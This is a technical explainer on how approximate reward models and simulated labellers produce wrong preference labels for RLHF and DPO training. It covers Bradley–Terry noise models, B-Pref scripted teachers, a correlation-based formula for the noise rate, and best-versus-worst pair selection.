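# Noisy Preference Labels from Approximate Reward Models

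## Preference labels and the missing true reward

Developers train language models partly on preference labels. A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a person or program judged better, and training makes responses like the preferred one more probable. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) put the share of wrong labels at 20 to 40% of the pairs that developers use for this kind of training. Many labels now come from software, often from a reward model, a neural network that scores responses in imitation of human judgement. A reward model only approximates what people want, and its mistakes produce wrong labels.

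The wider method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) extended it to large neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the clip that looked better. The system learned most of the tasks from between 30 minutes and five hours of these choices. With language models, people compare texts instead of clips, and the rest of the procedure is much the same.

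### From comparisons to a score

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label marking which response was chosen and which was rejected. The usual reason for asking for a comparison instead of a mark out of ten, which would carry more information, is that people struggle to give accurate absolute ratings and find it easier to choose between two options (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, *RLHF Workflow*, 2024). Some labelling interfaces offer a graded scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers generally reduce the answer to a binary choice before training. The label is also purely relative. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, points out that both responses may be wrong and the chosen one only less wrong.

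To learn from such labels one needs an account of how they relate to quality. The standard account posits a reward function, which assigns a number to every response given its prompt, higher for better. The true reward, written r*, is the version of this score that captures what people want. The margin of a pair is the difference in reward between its two responses. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952, converts the margin into a probability:

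P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−m), where m = r*(A) − r*(B)

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the margin. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a margin of 1 gives 73% and a margin of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins. The formula depends only on the margin, so adding five points to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the zero point of the reward is arbitrary.

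The Bradley-Terry formula rests on assumptions about annotators, which *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out. Every response has one fixed value. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the value of each response and picks the response with the higher total. The difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution. A normal distribution would instead give the older Thurstone model, whose curve has a similar shape. The paper attributes the logistic version's popularity to a better empirical fit and mathematical convenience.

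### Two ways to train on the labels

The older method has two stages. Developers first build a reward model by replacing a language model's last layer with one that produces a single number, then training the model so that its scores make the recorded labels probable under the Bradley–Terry formula. They then optimize the language model against this reward model, usually by reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because the reward model is reliable only on responses like those it has seen. An alternative that requires less computation is to generate many responses and keep the one with the highest score. Both kinds of optimization can lead to overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls.

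Direct preference optimization, or DPO, removes the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a known result: for any reward function, the best language model under the drift penalty has the starting model's probabilities, reweighted by an exponential of the reward. Solving that equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

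where x is the prompt, y the response, π the model in training, π_ref the starting model and β the strength of the penalty. Bradley–Terry uses only differences between responses to one prompt, so the last term cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can minimize directly on the preference pairs, with the language model itself serving as an implicit reward model.

In both routes, each label pulls the model's margin towards the response it names, with a force equal to one minus the probability that the model gave to that label. Suppose the model already scores the better response higher by 1. A correct label then widens the margin with a force of 0.27, while a wrong label narrows it with a force of 0.73, almost three times as large. If labels on many similar pairs split 73 to 27 in favour of the better response, the two forces balance and the margin stays at 1. This balance lets training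 recover the size of a margin as well as its direction, so some disagreement in the labels is useful. But if the labels split in a different proportion because the labeller's scores are off, the margin settles at a value that the true reward does not support.

### Why nobody can read off the true reward

For some tasks, a program can check whether a response is correct. Examples include solving a mathematics problem, writing code that must pass tests, and following an instruction to use only lowercase letters. Developers can build preference pairs for these tasks automatically, using a correct response as the chosen one and an incorrect response as the rejected one.

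Most of what people ask of a system has no such check. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, but nobody knows how to write that formula, and a simple attempt tends to produce behaviour that satisfies the formula without satisfying the person. Text has the same problem. In *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different commercial chatbot, and asks which is better, a question with no reference answer.

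The true reward may also not exist as a single number. Lambert notes that preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on how the question is framed, can form cycles, and combine helpfulness, honesty, tone and length into one scale. The derivation by Sun and colleagues first assumes that every response has a fixed value. The true reward is best understood as an idealization, but it is hard to do without because a label can only be wrong relative to some standard. The case for calling a label wrong is strong when an annotator overlooked a factual error and weak when two sensible readers like different goldfish poems.

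### What stands in for it

Human labels are the most obvious substitute, but they are slow and expensive to collect. In *Lecture 7* of the same course, Lambert estimates that one human preference costs $1 to $10 or more, while one from a language model costs less than a cent. In the textbook chapter, he describes a human-data contract of about $500,000 as a small one. People also make mistakes, so their labels approximate the true reward too.

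The second substitute is an approximate reward, written r', which is any available score used to produce labels in place of r*. It may come from an existing reward model or from a general language model prompted to say which response is better. Dong and colleagues used a reward model because most open-source projects can't afford continual human feedback. They trained one with 8 billion parameters on a pool of public preference datasets, then used it to label new responses from the language model for the next round of training. On RewardBench, a test set of response pairs with known answers, this reward model picked the right response in 99.4% of ordinary chat pairs but only 65.1% of the hard ones, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

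Such labels are attractive because a small set of expensive labels can be used to produce many more at lower cost. *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning* (2024) reports that a weak evaluation model, trained on a small set of expert labels, could effectively label about nine times more pairs. The largest companies also use prompted models to produce preference labels. Anthropic wrote in *Claude's new constitution* in January 2026 that Claude ranks possible responses using the company's written principles, and that these rankings can be used to train later versions. Lambert says that AI feedback eventually became the default for preference labels, although leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive asset.

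Researchers who want to count wrong labels need a third kind of substitute, a reference that determines which labels are wrong. In Atari games the game score can serve as this reference, and Christiano and colleagues ran comparison experiments in which a program marked the clip with the higher score as preferred. Text has no such score, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated one large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the true reward. This gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred, and the researchers fitted smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to those labels. The gold model is deliberately larger, which, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains, imitates the real situation, in which human preferences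 are too complex for a finite network to capture.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) still uses this design, with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model labeling up to 300,000 pairs to train reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The design lets the experimenter score every label and every final output, but the gold reward model itself learned from human data and makes errors of its own. An error rate measured against it is therefore a rate of disagreement with that model, and applies to people only to the extent that the model's judgments match theirs.

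### Two models under one name

The word "proxy" causes confusion in this literature. Gao, Schulman and Hilton use it for the reward model that they fit to the labels, while Dong and colleagues use it for the model that produces the labels. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's 2022 experiment, every label agreed with the gold score, so any fault in the fitted model came from its limited size and data. In the workflow of Dong and colleagues, some labels are wrong before training begins, and a model trained on them can learn those errors and add its own. "Approximate reward" is a clearer name for the source of the labels, and "trained reward model" for the model that developers fit to them. Many papers also call the labeller an "oracle", whether it is a person or a program, which does not imply that it is especially accurate.

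### Counting the wrong labels

The noise rate is the share of labels that contradict the order given by the true reward. A rate of 0% means every label identifies the better response, and random labeling would give 50%. Because the rate is an average, it can hide differences between examples. *CleanRM* (2026), which deals with good-or-bad labels on single responses, gives each example its own probability of a flipped label, with separate values for good responses marked bad and bad responses marked good.

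An approximate reward can look very accurate and still produce a substantial noise rate. The invented figures below cover eight responses to one prompt, paired so that response A always has the higher true reward. Each approximate score is within 0.2 of the true one.

| Pair | True reward, A and B | Approximate reward, A and B | True margin | Approximate margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
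| 1 | 2.0 and 0.5 | 1.8 and 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.1 | A, correct |
| 2 | 1.2 and 0.4 | 1.3 and 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.1 | A, correct |
| 3 | 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.7 and 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.2 | B, wrong |
| 4 | −0.3 and −0.6 | −0.5 and −0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | A, correct |

The two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.98 across the eight responses, yet one label in four is wrong. Pair 1 contains errors as large as those in pair 3, but its margin is wide enough that the label is still correct. Pair 4 has a narrow margin, but its label is correct because both scores are too low by the same amount, so the errors cancel. A label is wrong only when the errors on the two responses differ by more than the margin. Close pairs are therefore the most likely to be mislabeled. Sun and colleagues likewise assume that human annotators find it harder to tell two responses apart when their true scores are similar.

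A labeller that knew the true reward perfectly could do worse on these pairs. If it chose at random according to the Bradley–Terry formula, it would get 34% of them wrong on average. Those labels count as errors under the definition of the noise rate, even though training recovers the true margins from labels in exactly these proportions.

An approximate reward model can label pairs correctly even when its scores are far from the true ones, because labels depend only on the order of the scores. For example, if it multiplied every true score by ten and added three, every label would still be right. We can therefore infer little about a reward model's labels just from how well its scores match some reference. Anyone who trains on such labels needs to know what procedure turned scores into labels, what share of the labels is wrong and on which pairs, and whether human annotators would have done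 better.

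## Ways to generate a noisy label

The simplest way to turn scores into labels is to mark the response with the higher score as preferred. Researchers who study wrong labels alter this rule to control how many labels are wrong and which pairs they fall on. Gao and colleagues compared three such alterations in their 2024 work on preference noise. They trained a gold reward model with 11 billion parameters, sampled eight responses to each prompt from a smaller language model, and grouped the responses at random into four pairs. Each procedure below labels one pair of responses, A and B.

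### Three labellers built on a gold reward model

The random-flip labeller reverses a fixed share of correct labels:

1. Score A and B with r* and mark the higher one as preferred.
2. Draw a random number between 0 and 1.
3. If the number is below n, reverse the label.

This labeller simulates accidental errors, such as clicking the wrong button, which are as likely on an easy pair as on a hard one. It requires only knowing which response is better, so anyone with trusted labels can run the last two steps without scores.

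The stochastic labeller makes mistakes mostly on close pairs:

1. Compute the true margin, m = r*(A) − r*(B).
2. Compute p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m/γ)), where γ, the temperature, is a positive number.
3. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. Prefer A if it is below p, and B otherwise.

With γ = 1 this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Raising the temperature makes the labeller less reliable and its choices closer to 50/50. The method needs the true margin as a number, which nobody has outside an experiment. It represents inconsistent human judgement, where a person would sometimes choose differently on a second reading.

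The Gaussian-noise labeller ranks by a corrupted score:

1. Draw two independent errors from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation δ.
2. Add one error to each true reward, so that r'(A) = r*(A) + error and likewise for B.
3. Prefer the response with the higher r'.

The mean has no effect, because it shifts both scores equally. The difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of √2 × δ, so the labeller picks A with probability Φ(m / (√2 δ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This labeller represents a reward model that has learned people's preferences imperfectly. Simulating it requires r*, but labelling with an actual learned reward model requires only r'.

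The chance of a wrong label follows directly from these formulas. The settings below are illustrative.

| Labeller | True margin 0.2 | True margin 1 | True margin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flip, n = 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Stochastic, γ = 1 | 45% | 27% | 5% |
| Gaussian noise, δ = 1.2 | 45% | 28% | 4% |

The stochastic and Gaussian-noise labellers behave almost the same here, although the first represents a person and the second a machine. They differ noticeably only at very wide margins. At a margin of 6, the stochastic labeller is wrong about once in 400 labels, and the Gaussian-noise labeller about once in 5,000. To compare the labellers fairly, Gao and colleagues tuned γ and δ on 1,000 sampled examples until each labeller reached the same target noise rate.

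### Existing error and added noise

Gao and colleagues point out that the stochastic labeller requires a gold reward, which is unavailable in practice, while the Gaussian-noise labeller requires only an approximate one. A real reward model's score already has the form r' = r* + error, so a developer can label by preferring the response with the higher r', without adding Gaussian noise. Any wrong labels come from the model's own errors. The experiment needs randomly drawn errors because it starts from a gold reward, which by definition has none.

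Adding Gaussian noise to a real r' would therefore introduce a second source of error. If the model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the developer adds independent noise of the same size, the combined error has a standard deviation of 1.41, and more labels are wrong.

Adding noise to a real approximate reward can still be useful for imitating human annotators. A reward model gives the same label every time it scores the same pair, but human annotators don't. Someone testing whether a training method would work with human labels may want to make automatic labels less consistent.

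In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) added noise to labels that record which of two preferences is stronger, meaning which of two response pairs has the wider margin. They computed the margins from scores that several language models had given to responses in a public dataset, and called them proxy margins because no human had judged them. They then reversed 10%, 30% or 50% of the labels at random. In a separate test, they used a temperature to make labels most likely to flip when the two preferences were similar in strength. At 50% the labels carry no information, and the researchers treat that run as a removal of the signal rather than a test of robustness.

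Labels like these probably contain some noise even without added flips. When Chittepu and colleagues gave such comparisons to the language model GPT-4.1, its answers matched the order given by the proxy margins in 75.4% of cases, excluding ties. GPT-4.1 and the proxy cannot both have been right in the remaining quarter, but we can't tell from this figure which was wrong. The experiment's 10% and 30% refer only to added noise, so the total share of wrong labels is unknown.

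Labeling the same pair many times can distinguish added noise from existing error. Added noise varies between attempts, so a majority vote removes most of it, but existing error remains because the reward model's scores do not change. Simulated Gaussian noise can behave either way, depending on the code. If the program draws one error per response and stores it, repetition gives the same label, as with a real reward model. If it draws new errors for each comparison, the labels vary as a person's might. This choice made no difference for Gao and colleagues because each response appeared in only one pair.

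### When a label carries both

A harder case is sampling the label with the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives for the reward model's scores. Suppose the true margin of a pair is 1, but the reward model estimates −0.5. Preferring the higher score would always give the wrong label, while sampling gives the wrong label 62% of the time, so the added noise sometimes corrects the reward model's error. If the reward model instead estimates 0.5 for another pair with a true margin of 1, preferring the higher score always gives the right label, but sampling gives the wrong one 38% of the time.

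Repeating the first comparison a thousand times would separate the two kinds. Response A would win about 38% of the draws. One could calculate the reward model's margin of −0.5 from that rate, but not the true margin of 1, however many times the comparison was repeated.

Randomly flipping a reward model's labels corrects some of its mistakes, so the combined noise rate is lower than the sum of the two rates. If the model mislabels 25% of pairs and someone then flips 10% of all labels at random, a quarter of those flips correct a wrong label. The flips add 7.5 percentage points of noise and remove 2.5, which brings the noise rate to 30%. Sampling labels through Bradley–Terry usually raises the rate by less than the same number of random flips would, because it mostly reverses labels on pairs that the reward model scores as close, where the model's own mistakes also tend to be.

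Sun and colleagues built a labeller of this kind. They scored responses with openly available reward models and gave each label a probability of being correct that depends on the margin:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × |margin|))

This is the stochastic labeller with β in place of 1/γ. Six values of β, from 0.5 to 10, produced error rates from 38% down to 5%, a range they consider realistic for human annotators. But they counted errors against the same reward models that supplied the scores, so the percentages measure only sampling noise, not the reward models' own mistakes.

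Sun and colleagues assume that close pairs are harder to judge. Other formulas would also fit this assumption, as long as the probability of a correct label rises with the margin and stays between 50% and 100%. The Gaussian version meets this condition, but random flips do not because their error rate is the same at every margin.

The same β can also produce very different noise rates. If the rewards of the responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the share of correct labels depends only on β × s. Sun and colleagues calculate that this share is 67.5% when the product is 1 and 77.8% when it is 2. Readers therefore can't work out how noisy a paper's labels are if it reports only β or γ.

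### Scripted teachers for simulated robots

The practice of corrupting a known reward was already established in robotics. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, worked with simulated robots that walk, press a button or sweep an object to a target. The simulation supplies a reward at every time step, so a program can compare two short clips by adding up their rewards. The researchers call such a program a teacher. Earlier work had mostly used a perfect teacher, which they considered unrealistic, and they wrote one procedure with several adjustable faults:

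1. Add up the rewards in each clip. If even the better total is below a skip threshold, discard the pair.
2. If the totals differ by less than an equal threshold, return a tie, written (0.5, 0.5).
3. Otherwise, add up the rewards again with a discount that gives earlier steps less weight. Sample a preference from the logistic function of β times the difference.
4. Reverse the result with probability ε.

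The perfect teacher has an infinite β, no discount, and thresholds and ε of zero. Each of the other teachers changes one of these settings. The stochastic teacher has β = 1, and the mistaken teacher has ε = 10%. The myopic teacher has a discount of 0.9 per step, so a reward ten steps before the end counts for 35% of its value. The skipping and equal teachers each have one threshold above zero.

Only the stochastic and mistaken teachers involve chance. The myopic teacher would mislabel the same pair every time, for instance when a robot walks well for most of a clip and stumbles in the last few steps. The skipping and equal teachers only decline to choose, so they never name the worse clip as better.

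The equal threshold needs care because rewards grow as the robot learns, and a difference that was large at the start of training becomes trivial later. *RIME* (2024), following earlier work by Lee and colleagues, sets the threshold at 10% of the average reward the current robot would collect over a clip of the same length as the two being compared. For example, if an episode of 1,000 steps earns 400 points, a 50-step clip earns 20 on average, and the teacher declares a tie when the clips' rewards differ by less than 2 points.

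Gao and colleagues followed B-Pref but kept only its stochastic and mistaken teachers, arguing that people do not usually judge a text by its last part and that text annotation usually does not allow ties. B-Pref also has no teacher that represents a faulty reward model, so they added the Gaussian-noise labeller.

Scripted teachers may also be poor substitutes for people, even on robot tasks. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports that on some easy tasks, older methods did better with scripted teachers than with human ones, and warns that tests with scripted teachers can mislead. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one of the comparison methods did much worse with a scripted teacher than with people. Both papers used scripted teachers that always follow the task reward, so results with people can be better or worse than results with a perfect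 teacher.

### Recent uses

Researchers still use these procedures, often in new combinations. In *To Go Far, Go Together*, Kim and Choi (2026) simulated up to 100 users with different preferences for how a robot should move, and applied all five B-Pref faults to every comparison. They first weighted later steps more heavily, then discarded the pair if neither clip reached 10% of the user's average. They returned a tie if the clips differed by less than 10% of that average, and otherwise sampled a label with β = 12 and reversed 10% of these labels. Because the weighting came first, two clips with equal totals but different endings can receive a definite label, where the original procedure would return a tie.

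Of the five faults, the fixed 10% of reversals causes most of the random errors on all but close pairs. Each of the 25 steps in a clip earns between 0 and 1, and with β = 12 a difference of 0.5 in the weighted total gives the better-scoring clip a 99.8% chance of being preferred before any reversal. Kim and Choi trained each reward model until it agreed with at least 90% of noise-free labels on held-out pairs. A developer with only noisy labels could not apply that stopping rule, so the reported results under noise are probably somewhat optimistic.

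*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) uses Gaussian noise to simulate users of assistive robots comparing two experiences, with rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. Each evaluation adds a fresh normal error with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the simulated user prefers the experience with the higher result. The user picks the worse experience 24% of the time when the true rewards differ by 0.02, but only 0.23% of the time when they differ by 0.08. No labels are flipped apart from these errors. The arithmetic is the same as in the Gaussian-noise labeller of Gao and colleagues, so the code alone does not show what the error is meant to represent. Here it represents a person's uncertain sense of what feels better.

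*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) simulates what people choose and how long they take. It studies response times because a fast choice often signals a strong preference, which the label does not record. The paper compares Bradley–Terry sampling with a drift-diffusion model, a psychological model in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches the threshold for one option. Narrow margins lead to slower choices and more mistakes. Both simulations are set to an error rate of about 8%, and the paper adds a version without errors.

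### Hard and soft labels

A hard label names one response as better and contains nothing else. A soft label keeps the probability, for example 0.73 for A and 0.27 for B. The usual training loss accepts both kinds. If y is the weight that the label gives to A, and P is the probability that the model in training gives to A, then

loss = −[y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)]

The training update to the model's margin is now proportional to y − P, so with a single soft label of 0.73, the margin settles at about 1. Getting the same result from hard labels takes many labels on the same or similar pairs, but Kaufmann and colleagues note that large preference datasets typically contain each comparison only once.

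A labeller that always prefers the higher score sets y to 1 whenever response A scores higher, however narrow the margin. Training then never quite stops pushing the model towards A. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work showing that DPO can overfit to such deterministic preferences. A developer who has scores can avoid the problem by using soft labels, which preserve the size of the margin without deliberately introducing wrong labels. Sampling hard labels makes more sense when the aim is to imitate a human dataset.

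The tie in *B-Pref* is the simplest soft label. Lee and colleagues found that teachers that declared ties or skipped pairs were more useful than the perfect teacher on difficult tasks such as four-legged walking. One plausible reason is that a hard label on a near-tie, even a correct one, trains the reward model to predict different rewards for two clips of almost equal value.

For soft labels, the approximate reward's scores must be on the right scale as well as in the right order. Multiplying every score by ten leaves hard labels unchanged but turns a soft label of 0.62 into 0.99.

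Soft labels do not remove existing error either. In the earlier example, where the reward model estimates a margin of −0.5 and the true margin is 1, the soft label gives A a weight of 0.38 instead of 0.73. This is still better than a hard label for B, because training stops pushing the learned margin toward B once it reaches −0.5. Soft labels also make errors harder to count. A weight of 0.38 on the better response is below 0.5 and would count as one wrong label, but so would a weight of 0.01, which does far more damage.

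## How the quality of the approximation sets the noise rate

A label is wrong only when the error in the margin is larger than the true margin, so the noise rate depends on how large the errors are relative to the margins. If both are normally distributed, a short formula gives the exact noise rate.

### From error to noise rate

Take a pair with a true margin of D, and suppose that the error in its approximate margin is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation h. This is the situation of the Gaussian-noise labeller, with h in place of √2 δ, so

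P(wrong label) = Φ(−|D| / h)

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. When the true margin equals h, 16% of labels are wrong, and when it is twice h, 2.3% are.

The noise rate is the average of this probability over all pairs. Suppose the true margins are normal too, with standard deviation s. Their mean is 0, because it is arbitrary which response we call A. Then

noise rate = arctan(h/s) / π = arccos(ρ) / π

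where ρ is the correlation between the true and approximate margins, equal here to s / √(s² + h²).

*Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) gives a short geometric proof that the true and approximate margins have opposite signs with probability arccos(ρ)/π, where ρ is their correlation. Dividing each margin by its standard deviation turns the true margin into a standard normal variable G and the approximate margin into ρG + √(1 − ρ²)G′, where G′ is another independent standard normal variable. The point (G, G′) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The true margin is the dot product of this point with the arrow (1, 0), and the approximate margin is its dot product with the arrow (ρ, √(1 − ρ²)). The angle between the arrows is arccos(ρ). The margins have opposite signs exactly when the line through the origin perpendicular to the point's direction passes between the arrows.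 This happens with probability arccos(ρ)/π because the line is equally likely to have any orientation. When ρ = 0.71, the angle is about 45 degrees out of 180, so about a quarter of the labels are wrong.

The result is much older than reward models. *On the Approximability of Max-Cut on 3-Colorable Graphs* (2026) states it as Sheppard's formula, but *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2010) credits an earlier, equivalent result to Stieltjes. The result also follows from what *Robust Estimation of Realized Correlation* (2023) calls Greiner's identity, τ = (2/π) arcsin ρ. Here τ is Kendall's tau, the probability that two scores put a random pair in the same order minus the probability that they put it in opposite orders. The noise rate is the probability of opposite orders, or (1 − τ)/2.

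| Correlation of margins, ρ | Error relative to margins, h/s | Noise rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 10% |
| 0.81 | 0.73 | 20% |
| 0.71 | 1.00 | 25% |
| 0.59 | 1.38 | 30% |
| 0.31 | 3.08 | 40% |

An approximation with a correlation of 0.99 still mislabels 4.5% of pairs. When errors are small, the noise rate is roughly h/(πs), so halving the noise rate requires halving the errors. An approximation with a correlation of only 0.31 still labels 60% of pairs correctly.

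### A check against published settings

The error sizes δ and temperatures γ that Gao and colleagues tuned to reach each target noise rate allow a test of the formula, though they did not use it themselves. If their gold model's margins are roughly normal, a single value of s should reproduce the whole series of error sizes. At a noise rate of 25%, h equals s, and the published setting for the summarization task is 2.15. Setting s to 2.15 gives these predictions:

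| Noise rate | Predicted h | Published δ | Published γ | δ/γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 1.70 |
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.75 |
| 15% | 1.10 | 1.09 | 0.65 | 1.68 |
| 20% | 1.56 | 1.55 | 0.90 | 1.72 |
| 25% | 2.15 | 2.15 | 1.25 | 1.72 |
| 30% | 2.96 | 2.90 | 1.75 | 1.66 |
| 35% | 4.22 | 4.05 | 2.50 | 1.62 |
| 40% | 6.62 | 6.50 | 3.90 | 1.67 |
| 45% | 13.6 | 13.0 | 8.00 | 1.63 |

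The 25% row matches by construction, but the other eight rows are predictions. None of the gaps amounts to more than about half a percentage point of noise, which is less than the sampling error of a test on 1,000 examples. The dialogue task fits about as well with s = 1.25. So the normal model seems adequate for these two tasks, at least with simulated errors.

The size of δ is less clear. The paper's text defines it as the standard deviation of the error on each response, which would make the error in the margin √2 times larger and h equal to 3.04 at a noise rate of 25%. The fit above can't test this definition, because multiplying both h and s by √2 leaves the fit unchanged. The temperatures indicate that δ is instead the standard deviation of the error in the margin. A logistic curve with temperature γ nearly coincides with a normal curve whose standard deviation is 1.7γ, so the two labellers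 should reach the same noise rate when h is about 1.7γ. The published δ is between 1.6 and 1.8 times γ at every noise rate from 5% to 45%, in both tasks. If δ described single responses, the ratio would be about 1.2.

The published values therefore look like errors in the margin. Adding an error of 2.15 to each response's score, as the text describes, would give about 30% wrong labels on the summarization task instead of 25%.

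The same factor of √2 seems to be missing from the calculation by Sun and colleagues that gives 67.5% correct labels when β times the standard deviation of the responses' rewards is 1. That figure is right if β times the standard deviation of the margin is 1. But the margin between two independent responses has a standard deviation √2 times that of each reward, so the stated setting gives 72.5% correct labels. Measuring the noise rate that a setting produces is safer than copying the setting.

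### Why squared error misleads

Mean squared error, the usual measure of a numerical estimate's quality, is a poor guide to label quality. Rescaling the scores changes this error, the average of (r' − r*)², but doesn't change any of the labels. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, raise the same objection for systems that keep the highest-scoring of several responses.

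One proposed alternative to the mean squared error is the pairwise error. It measures how often r' and r* disagree about which of two responses drawn from the language model is better, counting a reversal as 1 and a tie under only one of the two rewards as ½. If there are no ties, it equals the noise rate. The pairwise error can be zero while the squared error takes any value. Conversely, if the true rewards of the responses to a prompt and the errors both have a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean squared error is only 0.01, yet a quarter of the labels are wrong.

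A reward model can also add a different arbitrary constant to the scores for each prompt. This changes no labels, but it distorts both the squared error and the correlation between scores pooled across prompts. The ρ in the formula is the correlation between margins, which for randomly drawn pairs equals the correlation between scores within a prompt. The pooled correlation can be much higher or lower than ρ.

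For example, suppose that within each prompt the true rewards and the reward model's errors both have a standard deviation of 1, so ρ is 0.71 and the noise rate is 25%. Suppose also that some prompts are easier than others, so average reward varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 3. If the reward model captures this variation perfectly, the correlation across all responses is 0.95, which would imply a noise rate of 10%. If instead the true averages are equal and the reward model adds a meaningless constant to each prompt's rewards, with the constants also having a standard deviation of 3, the overall correlation is 0.30, which would imply a noise rate of about 40%. The actual noise rate is 25% in both cases.

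Squared error contains some information that the noise rate lacks, because the noise rate counts a reversed label the same whether the worse response is slightly worse or terrible. Sriraman and Block show that a low pairwise error does not guarantee that the chosen responses have a high average true reward. A low squared error limits how much true reward is lost, if the scores are on the right scale.

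### The same reward model on different pairs

A reward model's noise rate depends on the set of pairs it labels. The formula depends on h/s, so more varied responses lower the noise rate just as a better reward model does. Sun and colleagues make the same point about human annotators, and prove under fairly general assumptions that pairing responses to different prompts raises the share of correct labels, because the average margin is wider. When a reward model labels such pairs, however, the arbitrary constants no longer cancel, so they become part of the error.

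Training can also make a language model's responses more alike. This reduces s, the spread of the true margins, while the reward model's errors may stay as large as before. If h starts equal to s and does not change, halving s raises the noise rate from 25% to 35%.

Benchmark accuracy may be a poor guide to the labels a developer will get. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy relative to a chosen distribution of pairs, and warns that a benchmark score may mislead when the benchmark's prompts or responses differ from those in training. The best reward models agree with about 94% of the labels in RewardBench, but the benchmark assumes that one response in each pair is better. A labeller that is wrong on 25% of random pairs would score 97.7% on pairs whose true margins are all two standard deviations.

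Park and Collins measured a similar effect in their simulation of assistive robots. They fitted a reward to a simulated user's choices and tested it on held-out pairs. On pairs with a true gap of at least 0.08, the learned reward reached 10% error after about 50 comparisons. On a test set with equal numbers of narrow and wide gaps, it reached the same error after 413.

The true margin is unknown in practice, but the approximate margin is available and also indicates which labels are doubtful. With k the approximate margin in units of its own standard deviation, the chance that its sign is wrong is

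P(wrong label) = Φ(−kρ / √(1 − ρ²))

For a labeller with a noise rate of 25%, this simplifies to Φ(−k). Labels are wrong half the time when the approximate margin is near zero, 16% of the time when it is one standard deviation, and 2.3% of the time when it is two. Wide margins reduce errors less for a worse labeller. With a noise rate of 40%, 26% of labels are still wrong at two standard deviations. Developers can discard pairs with narrow approximate margins, or generate more responses so that they can build pairs with wide ones.

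### Pairing the best with the worst

Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) used the second approach in *West-of-N*. They trained a base model on human preferences, sampled 64 responses to each new prompt, and kept only the two that the base model ranked best and worst. They then trained a new reward model on both the human pairs and these synthetic pairs.

In the normal model, this selection greatly reduces the error rate. Suppose the labeller is wrong on 25% of random pairs. If it picks the best and worst of four responses, about 11% of the labels are wrong. With eight responses, about 4% are wrong, and with 64, about 0.1%. Pairing the best of 64 with a random response raises this to about 9%, because the random response is sometimes nearly as good. The real figures are probably higher, since a large sample is more likely to contain a response that the labeller badly overrates.

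Pace and colleagues compared these choices on summaries of Reddit posts. Each reward model in the table was trained on the same half of the human data. The win rate is how often a separate judge model preferred the reward model's pick out of 64 responses over an ordinary response.

| Added training pairs | Accuracy on held-out human labels | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Two random responses | 70.2% | 85.0% |
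| Best of N and a random response | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Best and worst of N | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Adding labels on random pairs slightly lowered accuracy, which the researchers attribute to wrong labels, while adding best-and-worst pairs raised it by 1.6 points. Both sets of pairs came from the language model whose outputs the reward model would later score, so exposure to that model's style can't explain the difference. The results only partly fit the noise calculation. Best-and-random pairs should also have had fewer wrong labels than random pairs, but they gave the lowest accuracy of all, even though they improved the win rate.

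The researchers also used GPT-4 to check the labels, and found that more were correct when N was larger. They warn that with a large enough N, the selected responses could exploit the base model's flaws, but they saw no sign of this up to N = 64. They also prove that if the base model's preference probability is within ε of the true one for every pair, then as N grows the label is correct with a probability of at least 1 − 2ε. For an ε of 0.1, that is at least 80%. This condition is hard to meet because it covers every possible pair, including those with unusual responses that appear only in very large samples. The proof also assumes that the true preference is certain for some pairs.

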